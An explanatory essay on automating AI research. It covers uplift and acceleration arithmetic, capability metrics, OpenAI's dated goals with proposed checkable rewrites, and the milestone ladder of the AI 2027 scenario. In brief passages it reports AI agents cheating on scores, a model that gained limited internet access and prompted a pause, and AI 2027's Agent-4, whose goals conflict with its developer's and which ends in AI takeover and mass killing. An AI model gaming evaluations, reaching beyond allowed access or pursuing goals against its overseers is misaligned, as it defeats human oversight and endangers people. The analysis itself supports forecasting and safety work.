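# Milestones for Automated AI Research and How Forecasts Are Checked Against Them

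## What it means to automate AI research

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing AI research and development work that people did before. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range that starts with an AI suggesting hypotheses to a human scientist and ends with teams of artificial researchers carrying out every part of the work. Frontier companies are now somewhere between the two. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers at the company who run several AI agents at once all day, while people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

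People watch this kind of automation more closely than most because it could speed itself up. Better AI would do more of the research, which would produce better AI, and years of progress might take only months. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), and some researchers at the AI companies think it could set off what Fortune (2026) describes as an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly outrun humanity's ability to control them. Chan and colleagues are more guarded, writing that faster progress would bring forward AI's benefits but also its use in weapons and the loss of jobs, while laws and institutions would still take years to adapt. Safety research might also lag, since safety is harder to measure than capability.

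Companies have begun to set dates for building automated AI researchers, and forecasters have published their own. Checking these dates requires knowing what AI research consists of and what is supposed to get faster.

### Six phases of the work

Developers create a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, through a very large training run. Thousands of chips adjust the model's parameters, first until it predicts text well (pre-training) and then until it answers questions and completes tasks usefully (post-training). Much of the research involves finding changes to this process that make the next model better, and testing them with little compute before using them in a large run.

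Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The tasks fall into six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The list is modeled on O\*NET, the database economists use to split about 1,000 American jobs into tasks.

- **Decide:** the team chooses to spend this month's time and chips on the recipe and not on a rival idea.
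- **Design:** it works out an experiment, including which model to train, what to compare it with and what result would count as a gain.
- **Build:** it writes the experiment code and assembles the programming problems.
- **Run:** it starts the training and watches it, because a run can go wrong halfway and somebody has to notice and restore it.
- **Analyze:** it finds out whether the scores rose, and whether they rose because the model programs better or because it found a way to cheat.
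- **Communicate:** it writes a memo with the main findings for the people who control the larger budget.

The next step is to decide whether to scale up the recipe. The recipe enters a core training run and improves a model that people use only if it is scaled up and still works. OpenAI points out that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a human leads most of the work. At 3, it does large parts under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, but the scale helps in interpreting other people's claims. For example, "AI does 80% of our research" could describe a company at level 2 on most tasks or one at level 4.

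Some tasks on the list are being automated sooner than others. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories, high-level planning made up a minimal share. A list of human tasks may also eventually become misleading, since AIs doing research might not need memos.

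### From faster coding to faster progress

Claims about speed in AI research usually concern one of three quantities. Coding uplift is how many times faster people write software with AI than without it. Labor uplift is the same ratio for everything researchers do, including meetings and thinking. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period. A large coding uplift can occur alongside a small acceleration.

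If a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes that half four times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of a week, so the whole job goes 1/0.625 = 1.6 times faster. If coding became eight times faster, the overall speedup would be about 1.8. Even if coding took no time at all, the speedup would be only 2, because the other half of the job would take as long as before.

This assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they write more code when it takes less effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that if the new lines are as good as the old ones,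 every standard economic model puts the labor uplift above 2, though some METR colleagues disagree. That result depends heavily on the quality of the new lines. If non-coding work took half the time and were a strict bottleneck, useful code output could at most double, however fast the coding. An eightfold increase in lines therefore suggests that either the extra code has replaced other kinds of work or much of it is worth little, and a line count can't show which.

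Evidence from ordinary software companies suggests that bottlenecks limit the gains from faster coding. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding productivity rose, but software output rose by less. When firms used AI agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes went back for revision.

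Even "labor uplift" has several meanings, which give different numbers. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes three. (Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model.) An uplift of 4 might mean that the company would do equally well without AI if its staff did everything, from typing to meetings, four times as fast. It might mean that AI is worth as much as having four times the staff, which is a considerably smaller gain than four times the speed because people get in each other's way. Or it might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This last measure gives higher numbers because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Forecasting models generally require the first measure, the speed of the staff.

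Any speed-up figure also needs a stated baseline. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. This 1.8-fold speed-up is relative to using an older AI on one task, not to working without AI.

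From labor to progress there is a further loss, because researchers have to test their ideas and tests need chips. Redwood Research offers a rough formula for it:

progress in algorithms = (labor uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

Here "growth" means growth beyond what would have happened anyway. With no extra compute, a labor uplift of 4 makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast. On the same estimate, better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the other third, so overall AI progress is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75, times as fast. For the researcher in the earlier example, a coding uplift of 4 becomes a labor uplift of 1.6, which speeds up algorithmic progress 1.3 times and overall AI progress 1.2 times.

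The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers any labor exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, and across that range a labor uplift of 4 gives an acceleration of 1.3 to 2.1. The uncertainty is greater when estimating the labor uplift needed for a given acceleration. Redwood Research thinks that doubling the pace of AI progress takes a labor uplift of about 5. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives labor and compute equal weight and gets 4 to 9 at first, rising to perhaps 10 as the easier discoveries run out. Anthropic, in its report on Mythos Preview, mentioned an uplift of 4 and said that a doubling would take roughly ten times what it observed, which would be about 40. Redwood Research did not believe that figure, and it is hard to reconcile with either of the other calculations. These differences come from the models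 of research used, so a better survey of employees would not remove them.

The size of an acceleration also depends on the baseline, since the current pace looks faster when compared with a slower period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities there advancing about twice as fast as before. Cotra describes the baseline as the preceding twelve months, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives it as March 2024 to October 2025 and puts the uncertainty range for the speedup at about 1.3 to 3 times.

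Whether acceleration builds on itself depends on a loop that Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits into three links: more capable models supply more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort yields more capable models. The loop speeds up only if the three links together are strong enough, and Davidson thinks a shortage of compute could weaken the second. If the loop doesn't speed up, Davidson still expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, fitting a decade's advances into three to five years. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating tasks leads so directly to faster progress. Narayanan points out that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship only moderately faster and still need people. On this view, the human share of research shrinks to the work that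 nobody can specify as a task, and that work remains a bottleneck.

### What the measurements measure

To say that capabilities are improving "twice as fast", we need a scale to measure them on. One candidate is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a company trains a model with three times as many operations, and new methods make each operation twice as effective, effective compute has grown sixfold. The weakness of this measure, as Epoch AI notes, is that nobody knows how much effective compute a model needs to match a top researcher.

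The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on test results instead. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, using models that took several of the same tests to work out which tests are harder. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, scores 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic's internal version is called AECI. "Twice as fast" on either index means twice as many points per year, which doesn't mean that a model becomes twice as good at any particular task.

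METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours, however long the model takes. It does not mean that the model can stand in for an employee for five hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones.

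These scales capture little of research taste, the skill of choosing which directions and experiments are worth pursuing. In the example above, the team needs taste to pick the recipe and to decide whether to scale it up. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but fell well short in choosing goals. Later evidence points the same way. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

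### Goals, thresholds, scenarios and forecasts

Statements about automated research come in four kinds, and a test that suits one can be unfair to another.

A goal is something a company says it aims to build by a date. OpenAI, for example, aims to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. It meets the goal if the system exists by then, and nearly all the difficulty in judging this comes from how the system is described. OpenAI's earlier goal, an automated research intern by September 2026, was for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. That description doesn't specify how many such tasks the system must manage or how often it must succeed. Missing a goal shows that the company was too hopeful, but it breaks a promise only if the company also made one.

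A threshold is a capability level or rate of progress at which a company has said it will take set safety measures, and it usually has no date. As Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic's policy has a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Checking a threshold means finding out whether the company crossed it and whether the company then did what it said. People can honestly disagree about whether this one has been crossed, because its definition uses words such as "expects" and "plausible". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning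 threshold.

A scenario describes one possible future as a story with dated events. AI 2027, the best-known example, is not meant to be right about every event. Even if ten independent steps are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. A fair grader checks whether each event happened, how early or late it was, and whether the errors lean in one direction. A single miss is weak evidence about the scenario's overall accuracy, but if every event happens two years late, the scenario had the pace wrong, even if it had the order right.

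One outcome can rarely prove a probability forecast wrong, because the forecast gives some chance to many outcomes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisited a January forecast of the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. A result of 45 hours would therefore be a mild surprise. A grader needs many such forecasts to see whether results fall outside the stated ranges more often than they should. The measurement also has to stay the same, and METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite in November 2026, so anyone grading this forecast must say which version counts.

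### Median and most likely dates

The upper figure in Cotra's forecast is 16 hours above the median, while the lower figure is only 9 hours below it. Forecasts of when something will happen tend to be similarly skewed toward later dates, because an event can come only a little sooner than expected but may come decades later, or never.

The median of such a forecast can be later than its most likely year. For example, a forecaster might give an automated AI researcher a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and 35% later than that or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, because the cumulative probability is 45% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029. This forecaster could publish a scenario set in 2027 because it is the most likely year, yet still think the automated researcher probably won't arrive that year. A colleague with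 exactly the same view could report the median of 2029, and the two would seem to disagree by two years.

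## The goals AI companies have set, and how to make them checkable

OpenAI appears to be the only leading AI company with public dates for automating its own research. In a livestream on October 28 (OpenAI, 2025), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company was planning for AI research interns by September 2026 that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a large amount of compute. By March 2028, OpenAI hoped to have "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", or a "fully automated AI researcher".

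Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong, but that the company was planning its work around them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called both goals "plausible" and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." Altman then wrote on X that OpenAI aimed to use hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and that it might "totally fail", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

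"Plausible" is hard to grade because people can use it for an event they give a 20% chance or a 70% chance. If neither system ever appeared, Altman could still say that both had been plausible in 2025. Other people also tend to drop the hedge when they repeat the goal. The headline of Bellan (2025), *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, omits it, and The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction". Altman did something similar at a developer event in September 2026, when he said that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would have an intern within twelve months (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). A fair grader would use the original wording, which described a goal without a probability of reaching it.

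### How the wording changed

In the October 2025 version, the intern was supposed to make OpenAI's researchers faster. By the next spring, OpenAI was describing it by the length of the tasks it could do. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that Pachocki wanted a system that could take over tasks that "would take a person a few days". A system could pass one of these tests and fail the other. It might finish three-day tasks too rarely or too expensively to speed up anyone's work. Coding tools might also speed everyone up without ever finishing a three-day task alone. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the goal, it used the description based on task length.

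In an April 2026 podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), the host asked Pachocki how OpenAI would know when it had an intern, and what kind of workflow would show it. Pachocki said an intern differs from a full researcher in "the span of time that we would have it work mostly autonomously", or in how specific the instructions need to be. An intern could carry out a particular idea for improving a model. Pachocki did not expect any system in 2026 to succeed if simply told to "go solve alignment", meaning to work out how to make AI systems reliably act as people intend.

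This distinction is useful, but it isn't yet a test because Pachocki put no number on either the time or the specificity. The two can also vary independently. A system might work alone for three weeks on a task that someone has spelled out in forty pages, or for only an afternoon on a one-line request. It is unclear which is closer to an automated researcher.

The description of the 2028 system has changed more. Heaven's article describes a group of agents that would tackle problems too large or complex for people, in fields from mathematics and biology to business and policy. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) listed an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals in *Built for broad benefit*, but they gave the March 2028 date for a weaker prediction, that the company "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems" working alongside its own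 researchers. In September, OpenAI again gave the date for the automated researcher, which it described as working "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment.

The June wording sets a lower bar, because AI could do a significant fraction of a company's research without any one system being able to run a large project. The mention of supervision is a smaller retreat than it looks, since Pachocki had already told Heaven that people would stay in charge and set the goals. Altman and Pachocki also wrote in June that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, so the change may partly reflect what OpenAI wants rather than what it thinks it can build. Some press coverage has set a higher bar. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions, which is not in OpenAI's wording.

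### Other companies

Anthropic's prediction of when "powerful AI" will arrive is a forecast, not a goal. Heaven quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting to build the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data center, but that goal has no date. On automated research, Anthropic has asked the industry to slow down before AI can develop its own successor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

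Two Meta researchers, Weston and Foerster (2025), argue for a different aim in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They want to build systems that are good at doing research with people, from coming up with ideas to running experiments. They think this is safer and more achievable than building AI that improves itself, which they say "may take time to fully achieve". This is a research position, not a company goal, and it would be hard to set a deadline for it.

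Google DeepMind, xAI and the leading Chinese companies appear to have published no comparable dated goal for automated AI research, though this is hard to confirm because executives often mention dates in interviews. The lack of a dated goal is also little indication of how much a company is automating. Anthropic, for example, has published a good deal about how much of its code AI writes but hasn't named a date for an automated researcher. Only companies that set dates can miss them, so a fair comparison of track records wouldn't penalize OpenAI simply for setting a goal that people can check.

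### Nine questions to ask about a goal

The questions below apply to any dated goal. The examples come mostly from OpenAI's goal for March 2028.

1. What is the system? It could be one model, a team of agents or everything that engineers have built around them. It could be a product or a prototype that only staff use. If the company doesn't specify, it can count its best internal demonstration as success, or excuse a weak product by saying that the real system is still in the lab.
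2. Which tasks does it do? "Larger research projects" gives neither a size nor a subject. OpenAI's agents have done well at checking training runs and badly at complex inference code, so whoever chooses the tasks can largely choose the result.
3. How much do people direct it? A researcher who reads a weekly summary is supervising the system, and so is one who corrects it every hour. In OpenAI's data for the six months to July 2026, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.
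4. How often does it succeed? A system that finishes one project in twenty "can" carry out research projects.
5. What does it cost? With hundreds of thousands of GPUs, a company might complete one impressive project at a price it would never pay again.
6. When exactly is the deadline? "By March" could mean the first day of the month or the last. A company could also announce in July that the system had existed since the spring, and outsiders would have no way to check.
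7. Who decides? For the intern, OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and gave itself the grade, as Gear Live (2026) pointed out.
8. What counts as evidence? Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, succeed at 40, fail at 20 and leave 40 with an unclear outcome. The success rate is 40% of all the tasks, but 67% if the company drops the unclear ones. OpenAI's published success rates leave out uncertain outcomes.
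9. What happens if the company misses? OpenAI has named no consequence, and because Altman said early on that it might fail, a miss would need little further explanation.

Altman gave precision as a reason for setting OpenAI's 2028 goal. Asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), he said it was more useful to aim for an automated researcher by March 2028 and "define what that means" than to look for a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone. OpenAI's September 2026 report gave a rough task length for the intern, but no task length, success rate or limit on human help for the 2028 researcher. The company had some excuse for leaving these details open in October 2025, when nobody knew what a research system in 2028 would look like and a very precise goal might have pushed staff toward the wrong thing.

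### Rewriting the March 2028 goal

A checkable version has to let two independent people with the same evidence reach the same answer, whatever they think of OpenAI. One attempt, called the project version here, is based on the October 2025 phrase about larger research projects.

> Between October 1, 2027 and March 31, 2028, an AI system at OpenAI completes at least 20 of 40 AI research projects. Three outside researchers with no financial ties to OpenAI draw the 40 at random from projects that the company already plans to do and that its staff expect to take one skilled person at least a month (160 working hours). For each project, staff write a brief of up to two pages that states the question and what would count as an answer, then spend no more than eight hours helping. The system gets the same compute for experiments as a person would, and running it costs no more than $150,000 at the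 prices OpenAI charges customers. A project is complete if at least two of the three researchers, after seeing the code and logs, agree that the result satisfies the brief. A project that OpenAI cancels counts as a failure, and a pause for safety doesn't move the deadline. The claim is true if the researchers report 20 or more successes by June 30, 2028, false if they report fewer, and "not shown" if they publish no report.

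None of these numbers come from OpenAI, and each could be disputed. A month is about seven times as long as a three-day intern task. Eight hours of help is 5% of the 160 hours. The cost limit is roughly what a heavy user of agents at OpenAI already spends. The top tenth of its researchers each used more than $7,000 of AI per day in August 2026, or more than $147,000 over 21 working days.

The sample of 40 is a compromise, since month-long projects are expensive to run and judge. A system with a true success rate of 60% would reach 20 successes about 93% of the time, while one with a true rate of 40% would do so by luck about 13% of the time. A larger sample would distinguish the two more reliably. The random draw probably matters more than the sample size, because it stops the company from choosing projects that suit the system.

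OpenAI would have to cooperate, and it may not want to show outsiders its research plans. Outside assessment is still plausible, since METR has already assessed the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The "not shown" result is for cases where a company keeps the evidence secret, because secrecy is weak grounds for calling a claim false and even weaker grounds for calling it true.

The June 2026 wording leads to a different claim, the share version.

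> Between January 1 and March 31, 2028, AI systems do at least half of OpenAI's AI research work. Three outside researchers with no financial ties to OpenAI draw 400 finished pieces of work at random from across its research organization and estimate how many hours each would have taken a skilled person without AI. They credit those hours to AI if no person intervened between assigning the work and accepting it, and to people otherwise. If the researchers publish their report by June 30, 2028, the claim is true if the reported AI share of the hours is at least 50% and false if it is smaller. If they publish no report by then, the claim is "not shown".

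This bar should take into account what AI already does. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents were already doing 3.1/4.1, or about 76%, of the work as measured by running time. On that measure, AI was doing a "significant fraction" of the research nineteen months before the deadline. The share version therefore counts the human hours that the work would have taken. Success on short tasks would also be too easy a test. According to Constantin, Tejal Patwardhan, who leads some of OpenAI's post-training research, said in September 2026 that the company's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help.

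A weakness of the share version is that it counts the hours for low-value jobs that people would have skipped without AI. The outsiders could exclude work that nobody used, but they would then have to decide what counts as use.

Both versions are fair readings of what OpenAI has written, but they could easily give different answers. Suppose that in early 2028 the company's agents succeed at 90% of day-long tasks, and that a month-long project consists of twenty such tasks. If one uncorrected failure ruined a project, the agents would finish only 0.9^20, or about 12%, of projects, which is around 5 out of 40. Agents that noticed and fixed their own mistakes would finish more, but without such corrections they would need to succeed at nearly 97% of the day-long tasks to finish half the projects. People could still cut their projects into day-long pieces, hand most of the pieces to agents and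 check each result. AI might then do 60% of the work, which would make the share version true and the project version false.

Conversely, a system might complete 25 of the 40 projects but be so expensive or dangerous that OpenAI let only a few teams use it, and AI's share of the research might then be only 30%. OpenAI has already had to restrict a model in this way. In August 2026 it found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities, and moved work on it into higher-security environments. The computing power it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, according to its September report, and much of the freed capacity went to other models.

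If OpenAI announces in 2028 that it has an automated researcher, it will be worth asking which of these claims it means. Anyone forecasting the goal now should also pick one claim and write it down, because they will be tempted later to pick whichever came true.

### Why companies announce such goals

One reason to set such goals is to tell staff what to work on. Altman called the two goals the core of OpenAI's research program, and Heaven reported that the company was treating the automated researcher as its "North Star", to bring together separate work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Pachocki told Unsupervised Learning that the near-term quality of OpenAI's models would soon help determine how fast its research went. Research managers usually try not to worry too much about the short term, so a date helps justify focusing on it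 more.

Money is another likely reason. OpenAI announced the goals on the day it presented its new corporate structure, in a livestream where it also disclosed about $1.4 trillion in commitments for data centers. Altman said that if the research succeeded and people wanted the resulting services, the company would need far more computing power than it had already committed to. According to the Chinese report *奥特曼押注2028* ("Altman bets on 2028", 新智元, 2026), the June 2026 plan appeared on the day OpenAI confidentially filed to go public. 新智元 doubts that this was a coincidence and notes that OpenAI tends to publish a grand vision whenever it takes a big commercial step. The timing is only circumstantial evidence, since a company has to explain its plans when it restructures or sells shares. A sales pitch also would not normally mention past goals that the company had missed badly.

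OpenAI says it published the dates because the public ought to know. In the livestream, Pachocki said that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people in many important ways, might be less than a decade away. Pachocki sounds more worried in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay from the following September, which says "I am concerned no one is prepared for the consequences" of continued rapid progress. If the dates are meant as a warning, publishing them makes sense even when they are quite uncertain, because governments need time to prepare.

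These are all reasons to set an early date. An ambitious deadline motivates staff and attracts investors, and a warning does less harm if it comes too soon than too late. It therefore seems reasonable to read a company's goal as closer to its optimistic case than to its median forecast, unless the company says otherwise. OpenAI says it reached its intern goal on time, which is some evidence against this reading, but it is a single case and OpenAI assessed its own result.

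A goal also differs from an outsider's forecast because announcing it can help bring it about. A company that organizes its research around March 2028 will hire people, buy chips and drop other projects to meet that date. A forecaster who expected automated researchers in 2031 might sensibly choose an earlier date after the announcement, even without believing that OpenAI's leaders have special insight, because the announcement is evidence of how hard the company will try. But the effort will go toward whatever the company plans to count as success. If OpenAI's managers have the share version in mind, they may get very good at cutting research into small pieces for agents and do less to build a system that can run a project alone. The company also defines the goal, so it can get closer by loosening the definition instead of improving the system.

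A goal that also serves as a warning could prompt limits that keep it from being met. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that the leading developers agree on limits to AI development and not exceed them until they reach specific safety milestones, according to Sina's *OpenAI首席科学家预警* ("OpenAI's chief scientist warns", 2026). Pachocki thinks AI-assisted research on pre-training could produce a series of fundamental breakthroughs as early as 2027, and that safety research may not advance enough to let developers go at full speed. Altman supported the proposal, but the companies have not agreed on any such limits. OpenAI did pause on its own from September 20 to October 1, when it stopped training and evaluating its strongest models after one of them gained limited internet access.

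OpenAI could therefore miss its March 2028 goal because it took its own warnings seriously. A grader should still record a miss and record the reason separately. Slowing down for safety is a good reason if it is true, and the claim is much easier to believe if the company announced the pause when it began, with dates and the amount of work affected, than if it first mentions the pause after the deadline.

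## The milestones used in scenarios such as AI 2027

A scenario has to describe, month by month, what governments and rival companies would do about automated AI research, details that a forecast giving only a probability can leave out. AI 2027, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, starts with the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 and reaches superintelligence two and a half years later.

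The forerunner of AI 2027 was "What 2026 Looks Like", an August 2021 blog post in which Daniel Kokotajlo forecast the next five years of AI. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted $100 million training runs, sweeping controls on chip exports and models that reason in written steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists some errors. Two events happened earlier than Kokotajlo predicted: the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which never came.

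Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story up to AGI but "chickened out", according to an introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. After working at OpenAI, he founded the AI Futures Project and wrote the sequel with four co-authors, including Alexander.

### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people.

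In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that the team forecast computing power early and built the scenario's story on that forecast. The forecasts of when AI would reach each milestone came later and mostly explained the team's reasoning, because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The story's dates therefore rest largely on the team's judgment, and a flaw in the milestone forecasts counts less against those dates than it would if a model had produced them.

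AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. In late 2025 OpenBrain trains Agent-1, with about 200 times as much computation as GPT-4, and uses it for AI research. By early 2026 this makes the company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal it in February. Agent-3 automates coding in March, and by June most of OpenBrain's researchers have nothing useful left to contribute. Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better at AI research than any person and has goals that conflict with the company's.

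After an employee leaks the warning signs to the press, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, development continues, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design, which works, although nobody had time to be sure it would.

### The four steps of the ladder

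*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, defines four milestones and assigns each a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it.

| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the story | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 5 |
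| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same for the best human AI researcher's whole job | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 |

The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take, so it differs from a coding uplift or a labor uplift. It excludes progress from larger training runs, which the scenario counts as about half of AI progress. So when OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, its overall AI progress is only about five times as fast.

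To meet the full definition of SC, a company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 such agents. SAR has the same requirements for speed and number, but the agents must also choose experiments and interpret the results.

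The two higher milestones are defined using the gap between the median researcher and the best one. Measured in doublings of skill, an SIAR is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median. If the best researcher's work were worth four times the median researcher's (two doublings), an SIAR's would be worth sixteen times the best researcher's (four doublings). The standard for ASI is similar but covers every profession.

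Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder (SC) would make writing code about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only about five times faster, because the rest of research would become the bottleneck. In the AI 2027 scenario, algorithmic progress is four times faster at this point.

The multipliers also explain why the story has so much progress in 2027. The authors' median estimate is that people working without AI would need about three and a half years to get from SC to SAR. If the multiplier rises steadily from 5 to 25 over that period, the time shrinks to about four months, close to the five months in the story. The later steps are much less certain. For the last step, from SIAR to ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate 95 years of human work, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million. Even if SC arrived in March 2027, their median for ASI would be April 2028, four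 months later than in the story.

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* examines what a multiplier of about this size would require. AIs could reach 2,500 by choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times more from each, avoiding bugs that would have wasted half the experiments, and using 1/25 as much computing power per experiment. Any one of these would be remarkable. In the scenario, such speeds would not last long, which partly addresses the difficulty. Even at a multiplier of 100, the cost of training a given model might halve only five to ten times before research ran into diminishing returns. The short duration makes the multipliers less extreme than they look, but it doesn't show that research could go 2,000 times faster even for a few weeks.

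### Why the story is set in 2027

AI 2027 sets its story in 2027 because that was its authors' most likely year, or close to it, although their medians were later. For the superhuman coder (SC), their medians ranged from 2028 to 2030, and their most likely years were 2027 or 2028. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when the project began and 2028 by publication. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that they kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four fifths of the possibilities.

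Some readers missed this. In November 2025 the authors added a note about it to the scenario's introduction. Two months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that recent news articles had made substantial errors about their dates.

### From superhuman coder to automated coder

In December 2025 the team replaced its earlier forecasts with the model described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The main coding milestone is now the Automated Coder (AC). According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has reached AC when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model's calculations use a more exact definition, which requires the AIs alone, using 5% of the company's computing power, to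 be as productive as the human coders would be without any AI.

The next headline milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this means that, given three months and the resources of a large technology company, it could fully automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. The last headline milestone is still superintelligence, which must do the same jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional.

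SAR remains in the model as an intermediate step, but the definition is now less demanding. In April 2025 it meant matching the best researcher at 30 times the speed and in 30 times the numbers. Now the AIs must qualify as an AC and have research taste as good as that of a staff whose members all match the company's top researcher, but they need no extra speed or numbers. A company could reach SAR under the new definition without reaching it under the old one, so anyone who uses the term should say which version they mean.

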